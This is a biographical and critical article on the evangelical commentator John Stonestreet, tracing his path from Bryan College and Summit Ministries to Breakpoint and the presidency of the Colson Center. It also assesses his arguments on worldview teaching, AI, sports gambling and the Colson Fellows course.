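# John Stonestreet's career, from Summit Ministries to the Colson Center

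## Education and early work at Bryan College and Summit Ministries

John Stonestreet is an American evangelical speaker, broadcaster and author. He is president of the Colson Center for Christian Worldview, a nonprofit in Colorado Springs, and presents Breakpoint, its daily commentary on news and culture. *John Stonestreet*, a short profile by the Christian news organisation WORLD, credits him with co-writing five books. Before he joined the staff of the evangelical leader Chuck Colson in 2010, he taught at Bryan College, an evangelical college in Dayton, Tennessee, and held leading posts at Summit Ministries, an organisation in Manitou Springs, Colorado, that prepares young Christians for challenges to their faith at college.

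Stonestreet and his colleagues use "Christian worldview" to mean Christian belief taken as an account of all reality. They expect positions on politics, education, art and science to follow from it. The account is usually a story in four chapters (creation, fall, redemption, restoration). Stonestreet relies most on creation, because it includes the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image. He also says "biblical worldview", and the Colson Center once debated internally which adjective was better.

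Colson was special counsel to President Richard Nixon and went to prison over Watergate, the scandal that ended Nixon's presidency. He had become a Christian shortly before, and in 1976, after his release, he founded Prison Fellowship, a ministry to prisoners and their families. Stonestreet said in an interview with Summit Ministries that the growth of American prisons in the 1980s and 1990s convinced Colson that crime was rooted in a broken culture. Colson complained that California could build and fill a prison faster than he could start a Bible study in one. The theologians Carl Henry and R.C. Sproul pushed him to read widely, and his book *How Now Shall We Live?*, written with Nancy Pearcey, made "worldview" a familiar word among American evangelicals. He died in 2012.

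### Education

Stonestreet gave the fullest account of his education to Detweiler in *Clear Practical Advice for Parents*, a podcast interview for the classical Christian education company Veritas Press. He grew up in Northern Virginia and attended an evangelical day school from kindergarten through twelfth grade. He recalled that Christianity there was moral and passionate, and that people did things for the Lord. He chose his first college based on who would let him play basketball, which he admits was not very academic, and then transferred to Bryan College.

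Bryan required a course called Biblical Worldview, and Stonestreet kept two sets of notes in it, one for what he needed to pass the test and one for ideas from the lectures that he never wanted to forget. The idea that a person owed Christ loyalty in every part of life, including thinking, was new to him, and he calls the experience "an awakening". As far as he knows, Bryan was the first college to require such a class, apart from Calvin, a college of the Dutch Reformed tradition.

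He does not name the teacher. Two Bryan professors, William Brown and Gary Phillips, created the programme, and Stonestreet later co-wrote a textbook with them. In Cedarville University's *Torch, Fall 2003* (2003), Bryan's public information director, Tom Davis, writes that Brown arrived at the college in 1984 and became its president in 1993. The dates of Stonestreet's own studies are less certain. Bryan College's *Commoner 1997* (1997), the yearbook for 1996–97, quotes him calling a departing teacher "undoubtedly the best college professor I have ever had", so he was probably studying there that year or not long before. The course evidently influenced other students too. In the same yearbook, a liberal arts major describes learning to understand things through the "grid" of a biblical worldview and calls this the goal of Christian education.

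After graduating, he worked at Bryan in various roles while he began a degree at Reformed Theological Seminary. He chose the seminary partly because his theology was moving in a Reformed direction (towards the Protestant tradition that descends from John Calvin) and partly because it taught short January and summer terms. He would go to Charlotte or Orlando for about three weeks and come home with ten or twelve hours of credit. He finished at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School in Illinois. According to the Acton Institute, an American think tank on religion and economics, he earned a master's degree in Christian thought there with honours.

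At seminary, Stonestreet studied theology and church history, and then cultural anthropology and sociology, which he tried to approach using theological categories. These studies led him to a conviction that runs through his later work, that the central crisis of the culture is confusion about what it means to be human. He argues that people who disagreed only about right and wrong would be in a better position, because they would still agree about what a human being is.

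### Orr and Kuyper

Stonestreet told Detweiler that evangelicals came to worldview thinking through either James Orr or Abraham Kuyper. He himself came to it through Orr, and Colson through Kuyper. He added that the two men "weren't that far apart", though one could tell the difference.

Orr (1844–1913) was a Scottish pastor and theologian. In *The Christian View of God and the World*, lectures published in 1893, he observed that critics of Christianity had moved from attacking single doctrines to rejecting the whole picture of the world in which, say, a miracle could happen. A defender who answered one objection at a time would therefore always lose, since the objector's assumptions had settled each case in advance. Orr's remedy was to set out Christian belief as one connected system and compare the whole with rival systems.

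Kuyper (1837–1920) was a Dutch pastor who also edited a newspaper, founded a university and served as prime minister. In lectures at Princeton in 1898, he presented Calvinism as a "life-system" with consequences not only for worship but also for politics, science and art. He held that everyone reasons from a prior commitment of the heart, so believers and unbelievers differ from the start of any inquiry. He therefore concluded that Christians needed their own schools, newspapers and political party. His best-known line is that there is no square inch of human life over which Christ does not say "Mine". By Stonestreet's account, Colson took this to mean that the Christian's task is to go everywhere and say "his".

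The difference is mostly one of emphasis, and Kuyper cited Orr's lectures when he explained his own choice of terms. Still, the difference shows in practice. A teacher in Orr's line tends to compare systems of belief and argue that one of them is true. Bryan's course follows this pattern. Boling explains in *Foundations of Faith* that new students examine three major worldviews that together cover virtually all the world's religions and sects. Someone in Kuyper's line is more likely to ask what Christians should do in a courtroom or an art gallery. Stonestreet quotes Kuyper when he explains why Breakpoint comments on almost everything, so at some point he adopted Colson's approach without giving up his own.

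### Teaching at Bryan

Bryan College's *Commoner 2002* (2002) lists Stonestreet among the faculty and staff for 2001–02, the only firm date for his employment there. He belonged to the biblical studies faculty. According to the Acton Institute, he helped to develop a worldview sequence for the core curriculum and directed the Bryan College Worldview Team, which taught students to analyse worldviews through popular media.

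Davis's history in the Cedarville University magazine describes what looks like the same project under the name "worldview experience". Teams of Bryan students spent weekends with high-schoolers and introduced them to three worldviews: theism, naturalism (nature is all there is) and what the college called the transcendental view (roughly, that ultimate reality is an impersonal spirit). They then looked for all three in popular media. The exercise was based on the idea that a film or song carries a worldview whether or not its makers intended one, and that teenagers who can name the view are less likely to absorb it unawares. Stonestreet still reasons this way. He told Summit Ministries that culture is most powerful in what people take for granted, and gave the example of two televised award shows. A lewd performance by the singer Miley Cyrus caused weeks of outrage, while a mass wedding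 at the Grammys a few months later, which included same-sex couples, passed almost without comment. He thought the lack of reaction to the wedding was the better measure of where the culture stood.

Britney Weber reported in Bryan's student newspaper that the college had renamed the Worldview Team the Worldview Initiative and rebuilt it because most high schools now had their own worldview classes, teenagers preferred dialogue to skits and videos, and new technology had made parts of the programme obsolete. The new version put older pupils in small groups and added a seminar for parents and teachers. The spread of worldview classes is a sign of success, at least in the Christian schools that such teams visited.

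### Summit Ministries

David Noebel founded Summit Ministries in 1962 after nearly losing his faith as a philosophy student at the University of Wisconsin. His concerns were partly political. According to The Stand's *a battle of worldviews*, he worried that Christians were unaware of the communist agenda of Marx and Lenin and had no answer to it. Summit's conferences drew about 350 students a year until 1988, according to the organisation's *History*. In 1989 James Dobson, who had sent his son to one, featured Summit on his *Focus on the Family* radio programme, and attendance grew quickly. About 2,000 students a year now attend a Summit programme. Summit justifies its work by claiming that around half of Christians will renounce their faith in college because they cannot defend it, but it gives no source for the figure, and the claim about the cause would need separate evidence.

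A Summit student conference lasts two weeks. Students stay on site and hear 18 to 22 speakers, with a different line-up each time. Summit Ministries' *Summit's Teaching Faculty* lists Stonestreet among the regular speakers, along with a cold-case detective who writes books, a professor of Old Testament, a specialist in biblical sexuality and several full-time apologists, who argue publicly for the truth of Christianity.

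In the mid-1990s Bryan began to host a Tennessee branch of the programme. According to Davis's account for Cedarville University, it was meant to equip high school and college students to defend both "their Christian faith and the free enterprise system" on secular campuses. Jeff Myers, now Summit's president, worked on the Tennessee programme with Stonestreet. Both also worked at Bryan, where faculty members had to assess one another. Myers was Stonestreet's official evaluator and remembers being struck by how closely the students engaged in his classes. Stonestreet went on to hold several posts at Summit, including executive director.

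The order of these jobs is a little uncertain. The Acton Institute puts Bryan before Summit, whereas Myers recalls the two together. Both accounts could be right, because a Bryan teacher could work for Summit without leaving the campus. Neither the Acton Institute nor the Colson Center's *John Stonestreet* gives years for the Summit posts, but he was probably executive director sometime between the 2001–02 yearbook and his move to Colson in 2010. FamilyLife's *John Stonestreet* lists him as a senior content adviser to Summit while he was already president of the Colson Center. He still speaks at Summit's conferences, where he informally polls students on whether they have heard of Chuck Colson and finds that fewer and fewer have.

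### A criticism of worldview teaching

J. Richard Middleton, a biblical scholar who helped to start this kind of teaching, has made some of the sharpest criticisms of it. *The Transforming Vision* (1984), which he wrote with Brian Walsh, did much to spread the idea of a biblical worldview. In *Redeeming the Biblical Worldview*, a 2026 interview, Middleton complains that evangelicals have since reduced the idea to a package of beliefs that students are supposed to attach somehow to a field of study. He thinks these beliefs are often wrong as well, because many Christians use "biblical" as shorthand for whatever they already think is right. A joke that Davis recorded at Bryan illustrates the first complaint well. Students told one another to "just say 'worldview'" if they didn't know an answer.

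Middleton also thinks the package does social harm. Modern people, he argues, kept the old belief in universal truth but made human reason the judge of it. When reason produced no agreement, their successors gave up on universal truth but kept their autonomy, and people gathered into tribes of the like-minded. In his view, Christians who present their worldview as a list of absolutes become one more tribe and come to see anyone who disagrees as evil. Middleton offers no study of how worldview courses affect the people who take them. A defender of Bryan could reply that students who must explain naturalism before rejecting it at least have to learn what other people believe. The benefit depends on whether they learn a version of naturalism that a naturalist would recognise.

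His complaint about the contents is harder to answer. Stonestreet partly concedes it, having told Detweiler that "biblical doesn't always mean biblical these days". He and Middleton both start from creation and the image of God but arrive at different agendas. Middleton finds in Scripture a God who means to redeem the earth and bring it peace and justice. Stonestreet objected to a *Christianity Today* article because the theologians it drew on applied the doctrine of humanity to climate change and care for creation when, in his view, Christians had yet to recover the basics of what a human being is. If the same doctrine can lead two committed believers to such different priorities, moving from doctrine to a position requires a separate argument. The Tennessee programme's defence of free enterprise needs one too, and a course that simply labels its positions "biblical" leaves it out.

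Middleton and Stonestreet are much closer on method. Middleton says a worldview is "a lived vision", and he tells his students that they can't learn one from a course, any more than the boy in *The Karate Kid* could learn karate from a book. Stonestreet makes a similar point, citing Aristotle's view that people become what they habitually do. He prefers Augustine's version, that people are what they love, but he thinks the two belong together, since nobody loves a neighbour without practice. He argues that students can't just be told the right thing and then expected to swim against the current. He recalls parents who praised a classical homeschool curriculum because their children could tell Plato from Aristotle, but who admitted that the children had no idea how to apply either to the present. He would form the teachers first, because he says an unformed teacher makes a bad class even with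 a good curriculum, while a well-formed teacher can rescue a poor one. Speaking to youth leaders at a conference of the apologetics group Stand to Reason, he similarly called for a worldview "big enough" for students to live by.

His years at Bryan gave him some evidence for this. The students he taught were mostly firm in their faith, and when something shook them, he recalled, it was the moral fall of a parent or a youth pastor. Better arguments might not have helped. Myers said that the millennials now abandoning the faith had learned a little worldview in church, "maybe just enough to be dangerous". Both remarks count against any programme that relies on instruction alone, and two weeks of lectures in Manitou Springs can hardly form a habit, even if students go home with friendships and enthusiasm. Stonestreet's first big project with Colson, *Doing the Right Thing*, addressed this problem.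 It was a roughly college-level curriculum on virtue and how people acquire it, and the two men travelled together to speak about it.

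## Joining Chuck Colson and taking over the Breakpoint commentary

Colson hired Stonestreet because he thought Christians of his own generation, himself included, were bad at passing on their faith to younger ones. He explained this in a Breakpoint broadcast on 22 March 2011, citing the pollster George Barna's finding that six in ten people in their twenties who had been involved in church as teenagers were no longer spiritually active. He then introduced Stonestreet as someone who could "help bridge the Christian generation gap". According to The Stream's *John Stonestreet Named President of The Chuck Colson Center for Christian Worldview* (2015), the invitation to join the staff had come in 2010, but Stonestreet was still also working for Summit when Colson made the announcement.

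His first job was The Point, a daily one-minute radio feature with a blog where he and other writers argued with readers. As a sample of the new programme, Colson used an item on Lady Gaga, who had just given a strange performance at the Grammys. Stonestreet distinguished influence from respect. He said most of the students he worked with did not respect her and watched her the way people watch a train wreck. He added that students in a Barna study most respected relatives and other people in their own lives. This was good advice for parents, and although the feature was meant to reach young people, this item addressed their elders. Stonestreet spoke of what "our kids" see, and Colson asked his older listeners to pass the programme on to the young people they knew.

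The Point has since moved away from celebrities. None of the 21 features Breakpoint lists for March 2024 has a pop star in its title. They include pieces on a British decision on puberty blockers, the abduction of students in Nigeria and the biases of Google's chatbot Gemini.

Stonestreet's other early work was the speaking tour with Colson for *Doing the Right Thing*, the curriculum on virtue. Prison Fellowship's *Recalling Our Roots* (2012) lists it among Colson's last three efforts to rouse the church. The others were the Manhattan Declaration, a 2009 statement by Christian leaders on abortion, marriage and religious liberty, and Breaking the Spiral of Silence, a conference that urged Christians to speak out and at which Colson fell ill.

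### The succession

Eric Metaxas, the author of popular biographies of William Wilberforce and Dietrich Bonhoeffer, was the first person to replace Colson on Breakpoint. Short biographies of Stonestreet tend to omit this and say that he has presented the commentary since 2012. Metaxas was master of ceremonies at the conference in late March 2012 and had just introduced Colson when he noticed that Colson looked unsteady. Surgeons operated on a haemorrhage in Colson's brain. Later that weekend the Breakpoint staff asked Metaxas to carry on the broadcasts, as he told listeners on 10 April in *Different Voice, Same Message* (2012). He promised to continue until Colson "returns to this microphone".

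Metaxas knew the programme well from working on it in the 1990s. He told listeners that seeing the world rightly begins with the belief that God created man in his own image, so he and Stonestreet agreed on the central doctrine.

Colson died on 21 April. Five days later Prison Fellowship invited its supporters to join "Eric Metaxas and John Stonestreet on BreakPoint", and the two men shared the programme from then on. They were still co-hosts in August 2015, when Stonestreet became president of the Colson Center.

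It is much harder to say when Metaxas left. A Faith Radio biography of Stonestreet describes the two as co-hosts and lists a book published in 2017. A Colson Center biography, written for an event that was probably in 2018, calls Stonestreet "Radio Co-Host" in its heading but "the daily voice" of the commentary in its text. By November 2021, Metaxas had a writing credit on only one of the month's 22 commentaries. Even that credit may not mean he was still involved, because another went to Colson, who had died nine years earlier, and the staff had evidently reused an old script. Metaxas therefore probably stopped being a regular presenter between 2018 and 2021. None of these sources gives a reason. The inconsistent titles for Stonestreet suggest that Metaxas may have left gradually, with no single departure date.

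### How a commentary is made

Breakpoint appears five days a week and has grown longer over the years. Jeff Myers of Summit remembers it being two minutes long under Colson, a 2021 list has it at four, and Stonestreet now says five. He told Summit Ministries that Breakpoint is "not a breaking news organization". It usually covers a story about 24 hours later, once everyone has "panicked, freaked out, lost their minds", and explains why the story matters. Stonestreet finds it hard to decide which stories matter, because some get a lot of attention without being important.

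Listeners write to Breakpoint several times a week to ask for comment on particular stories. Stonestreet and Timothy Padgett, one of his regular co-writers, explained how they think about these requests in *What BreakPoint Is All About*, a Breakpoint commentary from 30 November 2021. They describe the headlines as the "when" and "where" of the programme, and the Christian account of the world as the "what". They treat a Twitter campaign to cancel a minor celebrity, for example, as evidence that people have an innate desire for justice but no adequate basis for it. They say they aim to teach people how to think, and that Breakpoint will have failed if its audience merely repeats what it has heard.

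This account clearly explains what happens to a story after someone has picked it, but it is less helpful on how stories are picked, since a writer whose doctrine covers everything can connect any headline to it. In practice, the choice depends largely on what is in the news. Stonestreet complained to Detweiler that he was "so tired of talking about sex" he could scream, but said that he did not always have a choice, given the cultural moment. Sex takes up less of the programme than this suggests. Of the 22 commentaries Breakpoint lists for November 2021, four are about sexuality or its politics. Three are about C.S. Lewis, because a film about his conversion opened that month, and others cover Haiti, Karl Marx, a retiring baseball player and Facebook's plans for a "metaverse".

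According to the same list, Stonestreet wrote only four of the 22 pieces alone. Shane Morris, who also signs himself G. S. Morris, shared the credit for five, Kasey Leander for four, and Padgett and the journalist Maria Baer for three each. The proportion of co-written pieces had risen by autumn 2026, when all eight of the recent articles on the Colson Center's *Breakpoint* page had at least one co-writer. Padgett had worked on four of them.

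The bylines don't show who drafts what. The commentaries are in Stonestreet's voice, and even one he wrote with Padgett can begin "When I was growing up". He reads them on air and puts his name first, so it is fair to treat the opinions as his, though the phrasing, and perhaps the choice of examples, may often be someone else's. Reprints can omit the co-writer. Christianity.com republished *What BreakPoint Is All About* with a biography of Stonestreet underneath and no mention of Padgett. The Stream, by contrast, credits both writers on its author page *John Stonestreet & G.S. Morris*.

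Stonestreet prefers to call Breakpoint a commentary rather than a radio programme, because radio is now one outlet among many. The Colson Center also sends it out as a podcast, an email and a video, and posts it on social media. Other websites and a handful of newspapers reprint it. Some pieces are repeated, such as one on Lewis and pain from November 2021 that aired again in October 2022.

Stonestreet presents a half-hour weekly programme, *Breakpoint This Week*, formerly with Ed Stetzer and now with Baer. They discuss the main stories, often ones that the daily commentary has already covered, and sometimes bring in a guest. In the episode *Sports Betting, the Super Bowl, and the Value of Work*, Stonestreet and Baer discussed gambling, and Stonestreet talked to the financier David Bahnsen about retirement. They also recommended Barbara Kingsolver's novel *Demon Copperhead* and a film about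 Christians whom militants murdered on a Libyan beach. Stonestreet also appears each week on WORLD's podcast for a conversation called Culture Friday. The programmes refer listeners to one another. The notes for the sports betting episode, for example, directed them to a Culture Friday segment, two daily commentaries and a Colson Center video.

### Artificial intelligence

*Breakpoint*, the Colson Center's commentary, has covered artificial intelligence since at least 2022. Its archive has pieces on the Google employee who believed a chatbot was sentient, an AI picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and the open letter in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause. Stonestreet nearly always comes back to what makes humans different from machines, and some of his answers are better than others.

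In *The Church in an AI Future*, Stonestreet (2024) borrowed one answer, based on ability, from John Lennox, an Oxford mathematician who writes in defence of Christianity. On this view, AI could play chess or find precancerous tissue on a scan, but it could not easily cross an unfamiliar room or detect sarcasm, because it lacked the general intelligence that lets people move between tasks. Stonestreet wisely added "at least so far". AI systems have become far more general in the two years since, and this kind of argument gets weaker with every new model.

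A year later, Stonestreet made a better argument in *AI and God's Creation Mandate*. He welcomed technology that relieves people of dangerous or futile work, which he regards as a result of the fall, but said that some activities lose their point when a machine does them. Someone who automates reading has not read, just as nobody would want AI to free them from eating a delicious meal or walking in the park with their children. This argument holds however capable the machine is, and it doesn't depend on theology, although Stonestreet adds the theological point that God could have sent a bulleted list of insights but instead sent a library of stories, proverbs and letters that takes work to understand.

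The fullest version is Stonestreet's commentary of 21 May 2026, written with Andrew Carico. *Human Exceptionalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by comparing two buildings in Paris, a comparison taken from the Catholic writer George Weigel. The Grande Arche de la Défense is a vast open cube of almost perfect proportions, while Notre-Dame has gargoyles, towers of different heights and stones of different sizes. For Stonestreet, the cube stands for the belief that reason can make things perfect, and the cathedral for the uneven beauty of what God has made. In his view, AI tempts people to admire it as they would the cube.

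He then turns to Unbound Charter Academy, an online school in Arizona that guarantees its pupils scores in the top ten per cent on standardised tests. Its teachers are two chatbots, Philip and Phoebe, available at any hour. He compares them with an imaginary Mrs. Smith, who has four children and stops work at four o'clock. He can see why parents might choose the chatbots, and he accepts that schools may use AI. But he rejects the idea that AI could replace her, because humans differ from it "not in degree, but in kind".

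Stonestreet bases this argument on Genesis. God made only human beings in his image and gave only them authority over the rest of creation. People made AI, so it ranks below them. He thinks it follows that efficiency cannot be the only measure of a school. A chatbot can gather information quickly, but wisdom and virtue come from slower dealings with other people. A friend of his in business practises "intentional inefficiencies" out of respect for those he works with. Stonestreet also draws on the fall. Human beings are exceptional and flawed, and the lesson of the Tower of Babel is that they should not do everything they can. He concludes that people must choose between the "seeming omniscience" of AI and the exceptional status of limited human beings, and that the future of humanity very likely depends on the choice.

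The most serious objection is that machines keep acquiring the abilities that seemed to set people apart. Center for Intelligence's *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* notes that people increasingly cite AI's performance as a reason to doubt human exceptionalism. The essay defines that doctrine partly by the superiority of human intellect and judgement, so further advances in AI could undermine it. Stonestreet's version of May 2026 avoids this problem, because if human worth is a status that God confers, no test score can take it away, and a newborn baby has it as fully as a professor does.

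This reply works, but it gives anyone who does not already accept Genesis no reason to believe in the status. It also makes the earlier appeals to ability irrelevant, though Stonestreet has not given them up. Two months before, Breakpoint's *The Human Brain Is Better than Artificial Ones* (2026) claimed that human intelligence is too complex to have arisen by chance.

Humans' place above chatbots in the order of creation also doesn't settle what to do about schools, since a parent can't tell from it which of them teaches fractions better. Stonestreet's claim that children need human mentors is more relevant and probably right, but it is a claim about how children develop, and he offers no evidence for it. He also concedes that good teachers are scarce, so some of the families who sign up for Philip and Phoebe will never have had a teacher like Mrs. Smith.

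Christians who share Stonestreet's premises can also reach a warmer view of AI. A contributor to the Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* calls it "a divine gift" for filling and subduing the earth, the Genesis command that Stonestreet also relies on. His best answer is the story of Babel, though it does not specify which technologies people should not build. He has been more definite about limits when following someone else. In *Josh Hawley, AI, and the Public Good*, Stonestreet and Padgett reviewed proposals by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri with evident approval. Hawley wants AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he wants rules to stop data centres from overwhelming local supplies of power and water. He also wants protection for children, after leaked documents showed that Meta had permitted its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors.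 Stonestreet and Padgett end by calling on Christians to "proactively regulate" themselves, their families, their companies and their communities, which leaves open how much of Hawley's programme they would put into law.

### Sports gambling

Stonestreet argues differently about gambling. His commentary *Is Sports Betting Okay?*, which seems to date from November 2025, draws on *What Would You Say?*, a series of Colson Center videos that prepare viewers for awkward conversations. It answers the claim that sports gambling is harmless fun and needs no regulation. Stonestreet gives listeners three things to remember: sports gambling is addictive and destroys lives, it victimises the innocent, and it corrupts sports. Each is a claim about harm that an atheist could accept. The format is also an odd fit for the programme's stated aim, because it gives listeners points to repeat in their next argument.

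Much of the evidence is in the Colson Center's earlier commentary *The Super Bowl and Sports Gambling*, from February 2025. It draws on an article in *The Atlantic* by Charles Fain Lehman, who called legalisation "a huge mistake" and reported that the financial misery falls mostly on already precarious households. Debt and bankruptcy support the first point well, and also the second, because they harm the gambler's family too.

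Two other pieces of evidence in the commentary are weaker than they look. It quotes a finding that reports of men's violence towards their partners rise by ten per cent when the local American football team unexpectedly loses. That finding measures the effect of the loss, whether or not anyone bet on the game. To blame gambling, one would have to compare places where betting is legal with places where it isn't. The commentary also cites an analysis of 1,132 "social casino" games, nearly all with age ratings that admit young teenagers. The analysis is worrying, but it covers casino-style apps, not sports betting.

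The claim that gambling is "harmless fun" is easy to rebut. A better opponent would admit that gambling ruins some people but reply that most adults who bet do not ruin themselves, that the state lets them take other risks with their own money, and that a ban would send the worst addicts to illegal bookmakers who offer no safeguards. The best reply is Stonestreet's second point, that the gambler's children did not agree to the risk. Even libertarians usually accept harm to people who have not consented as a reason for regulation. That harm justifies limits on advertising, credit and the size of bets. Whether it justifies making sports betting illegal again depends on how much betting a ban would stop, and his three points do not help answer that.

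### The audience

When Metaxas took over in April 2012, Breakpoint had more than 1,000 outlets and an estimated one million listeners, according to the note under his first commentary. The Stream reported more than 1,200 outlets in August 2015. The Christian Broadcasting Network's page *Breakpoint Online* lists nearly 1,400 outlets and eight million listeners a week. Google Play's author page for Colson lists two million listeners "at one point" in his time.

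The audience probably did not grow eightfold. The 2012 figure seems to be daily and the later one weekly, but even if a million different people had tuned in each weekday, the weekly total would have been five million. The number of outlets rose by 40 per cent at most, so an eightfold rise would have required the average outlet to go from about 1,000 listeners to nearly 6,000. The later estimate may count something else, such as the combined audience of every station that carries the programme, but nobody explains the method. The eight million also stays the same when the number of outlets changes. KARI 55's *Breakpoint*, a radio station's page, pairs it with 1,200 outlets instead of 1,400. That page still names Metaxas as co-host, so stations have clearly been copying an old press text.

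The number of outlets is more believable, because a station either carries the programme or does not. It shows that Breakpoint kept its place on Christian radio after its founder died, which was far from certain for a programme built around one man's voice. But it is a poor guide to how many people hear the programme. One broadcaster's Breakpoint log for late 2022 lists the commentary at 5:31 in the morning, and The Bridge Austin airs the weekly *BreakPoint* programme at half past midnight on Sunday. The radio figures also leave out people who get Breakpoint by podcast or email, who are likely to be younger than the radio audience. None of the estimates is broken down by age, so they don't show whether Stonestreet reached the people in their twenties whom Colson was worried about.

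## President of the Colson Center since 2015

The Colson Center made Stonestreet its president on 18 August 2015 and appointed Steve Verleye, a technology executive, as executive director to help him run it. Verleye had been chief administrative officer of Coinstar/Redbox, the coin-counting and DVD-rental company. He had taken the Center's training course and, according to The Stream, chaired a nonprofit that helps former prisoners with housing, treatment and job skills. Metaxas, who was still Stonestreet's co-host, called Stonestreet "God's choice" in a statement quoted in Carlson's *John Stonestreet to lead Chuck Colson worldview center* (2015).

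Stonestreet's predecessor was probably Alan Terwilleger, a fundraiser and longtime confidant of Colson. American Leprosy Missions' *Alan B. Terwilleger, Chair* says that he became president of the Center after being a senior vice president of Prison Fellowship. The page gives no dates, but his term must have ended by August 2015 and very likely covered most of the three years after Colson's death. The Center still belonged to Prison Fellowship in those years, so Terwilleger would have answered to Jim Liske, who became the ministry's chief executive in July 2011, according to VoiceAmerica's *Jim Liske*. Stonestreet had already taken charge of the training course, as Metaxas announced in *The New Centurions Program* (2014).

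### The separation from Prison Fellowship

Colson ran his prison work and his worldview work from the same place. In 2005 his ministry built a campus in Lansdowne, Virginia, for around $19 million, with recording studios and a building for conference guests. James Ackerman, a later head of Prison Fellowship, told Christianity Today that the founders first imagined it as a centre for the Christian worldview. After Colson's other ministries split off, Prison Fellowship needed less space, and in 2021 it agreed to sell the property to Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal group.

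It is not entirely clear how old the Center is. Its timeline, *Celebrating a 10-Year Milestone Moment*, says that Colson established it in 1991, along with Breakpoint. But The Pathway (2008), a Missouri Baptist newspaper, named only two branches of Colson's organisation, Prison Fellowship and BreakPoint, and put the training course under BreakPoint. The name "Colson Center" probably came later, and the timeline applies it to all of Colson's worldview work since 1991. By 2012, according to Salvo's *The Colson Center for Christian Worldview*, the Center included Breakpoint, The Point and the training course. The new nonprofit took over all three and also runs the annual conference, then called the Wilberforce Weekend. Prison Fellowship kept the prison ministry and the campus.

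Sources date the independent Center to either 2015 or 2016, and both are right. The tax filings in Siviq's *The Colson Center for Christian Worldview* give 2015 as the year of formation. Granted AI, a database of grants, dates the tax-exempt ruling to 2016, and the Center counts its independence from that year. The accounts fit this sequence. In June 2016 the organisation had net assets of $814,550, exactly equal to its first-year surplus, so it had started with no net assets. It also spent little more than half of what it spent the next year, which suggests that it was fully running its own affairs for only part of that first year.

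The August 2015 announcement came from Lansdowne. The Center is still legally a Virginia organisation, but its office is now in Colorado Springs, a few miles from Summit and in the same city as Focus on the Family. The date of the move is uncertain.

### The Colson Fellows course

The Center's main training course grew out of a 2003 meeting where Colson said that part of his calling was still undone, as Jim Van Eerden, a businessman who advised him, recalled in The Washington Times (2015). Van Eerden pictured an old Roman general who needed to know his centurions, the officers who each led about a hundred men. The Centurions Program started in 2004 with hand-picked classes of 100, and each member had to write a three-year plan for promoting a biblical worldview in their own field. The Center renamed it the Colson Fellows Program in 2016. *The 2016 Wilberforce Weekend* (2016), a special section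 that The Washington Times' advocacy department prepared with the Center, lists the program's national director at the time as Bill Brown, co-creator of the worldview program at Bryan College.

The course now lasts ten months, up from nine. Participants read a devotional every weekday and 12 to 14 books in total, according to the Colson Center's brochure for 2026–27. Twice a month they join a webinar, often with the author of a book they are reading, and once a month they meet with a local or online group, which the Center calls a cohort. CityBridge Church, which runs a cohort, estimates the work at about ten hours a week. The material covers the biblical story, then Christian hope, the image of God, and each person's calling. The brochure contrasts the course with education built on papers and exams, and says that the aim is "not merely to prove what one knows".

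Participants also lead other people through a four-part worldview study and write a Personal Mission Plan that sets out what they will do in their family, church and work. According to a Colson Center help page, Colson did not want the course to be merely an "input" operation. Those who finish receive a commission and swear to celebrate what is good, fight what is evil, supply what is missing and repair what is broken in their own "sphere of influence".

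The Colson Center's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) gives the example of Lauren Grenier, a middle-school English teacher in Texas. Her pupils used to lose interest when she mentioned Scripture. She began to bring in Breakpoint articles, including one on "bodyoids", human bodies without consciousness that scientists might one day grow for their organs. The pupils compared bodyoids to *The Giver*, a dystopian novel for children, and then discussed frozen embryos. Grenier's mission plan is to open a retreat centre for exhausted church workers.

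Much of the complaint that worldview teaching relies on lectures doesn't apply to a course like this. Ten hours a week for ten months is more than 400 hours, and people who have to teach a subject usually learn it better.

According to a June release from the Colson Center (2026), annual enrolment in the course rose from 224 in 2019 to about 1,800, and the course has commissioned 7,355 people in all. Michael Craven, its dean, attributes the growth to "an increasing hunger among Christians for deeper spiritual formation".

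He may be right, but the course has also become much easier to join. The early classes were selective and met for three residential weekends. Now the one big gathering is the national conference, where attendance is encouraged but not required. Since 2021 churches have been able to host their own cohorts, and there are now 133 church cohorts and 95 regional, online and international ones. The standard fee is $900, plus about $200 for books, according to the Colson Center's *How much does the program cost?*, but CityBridge charges $450. "Anyone can do it," says a business broker in the Colson Center's *2027 Applications for Christian Worldview Formation Program Now Open* (2026). Colson set out to train a small number of leaders, so part of the eightfold rise comes from opening the course to everyone else.

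Even with the wider intake, cohorts average about eight people. An organisation with 39 employees can run the programme because 1,158 former Fellows help to lead it.

Most people who start the course seem to finish it. The impact report gave a total of 6,233 alumni before the class of 2026 was commissioned, and the June release gave 7,355 afterwards, an increase of 1,122 from a class of 1,609. If both totals use the same method, about 70 per cent of the class finished, which is a good rate for a course that takes ten hours a week.

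All these figures measure enrolment and completion, not effect. There appears to be no independent study of the course's effect on participants. The Center publishes testimonials instead. Dondi Costin, the president of Liberty University, says he now thinks more clearly about the Christian worldview and explains it more faithfully, and an architect says he used to be a "detached" Christian. The testimonials are probably sincere, but the Center chose them, and anyone who pays for the course and gives it most of a year was keen to begin with. As an easy first test, the Center could ask everyone it commissioned three years ago whether they carried out their mission plan, and publish the answers. To find out whether the course made the difference, it would also need to follow similar people who had not taken it.

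### Videos, teachers and a documentary

The Center has added a project every year or two since 2019, when it launched *What Would You Say?*, the videos on awkward conversations. In 2021 it launched Colson Educators, which offers online courses, training days and professional development credits to teachers, mostly in Christian schools. The programme applies Stonestreet's view that a school should form its teachers before it addresses the curriculum. Chris Hobbs, a Colson Fellow who heads Indian Rocks Christian School, brought in the programme's director for a staff workshop. More than 60 of his staff have since used the programme's materials, and six have joined the Fellows course.

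The Center says that the programme has served more than 36,000 educators, but this figure is uncertain. The impact report, published earlier the same year, says in one place that the Center has trained over 40,000 educators and in another that it has "engaged" over 37,000, which is the number of accounts on the website. Teachers opened about 5,000 new accounts in 2025 and earned about 5,300 hours of credit, or roughly one hour for each new account. Some teachers evidently do a great deal, so many others must do very little. A more demanding version, a ten-month course for staff at more than 30 schools, is running in 2026–27.

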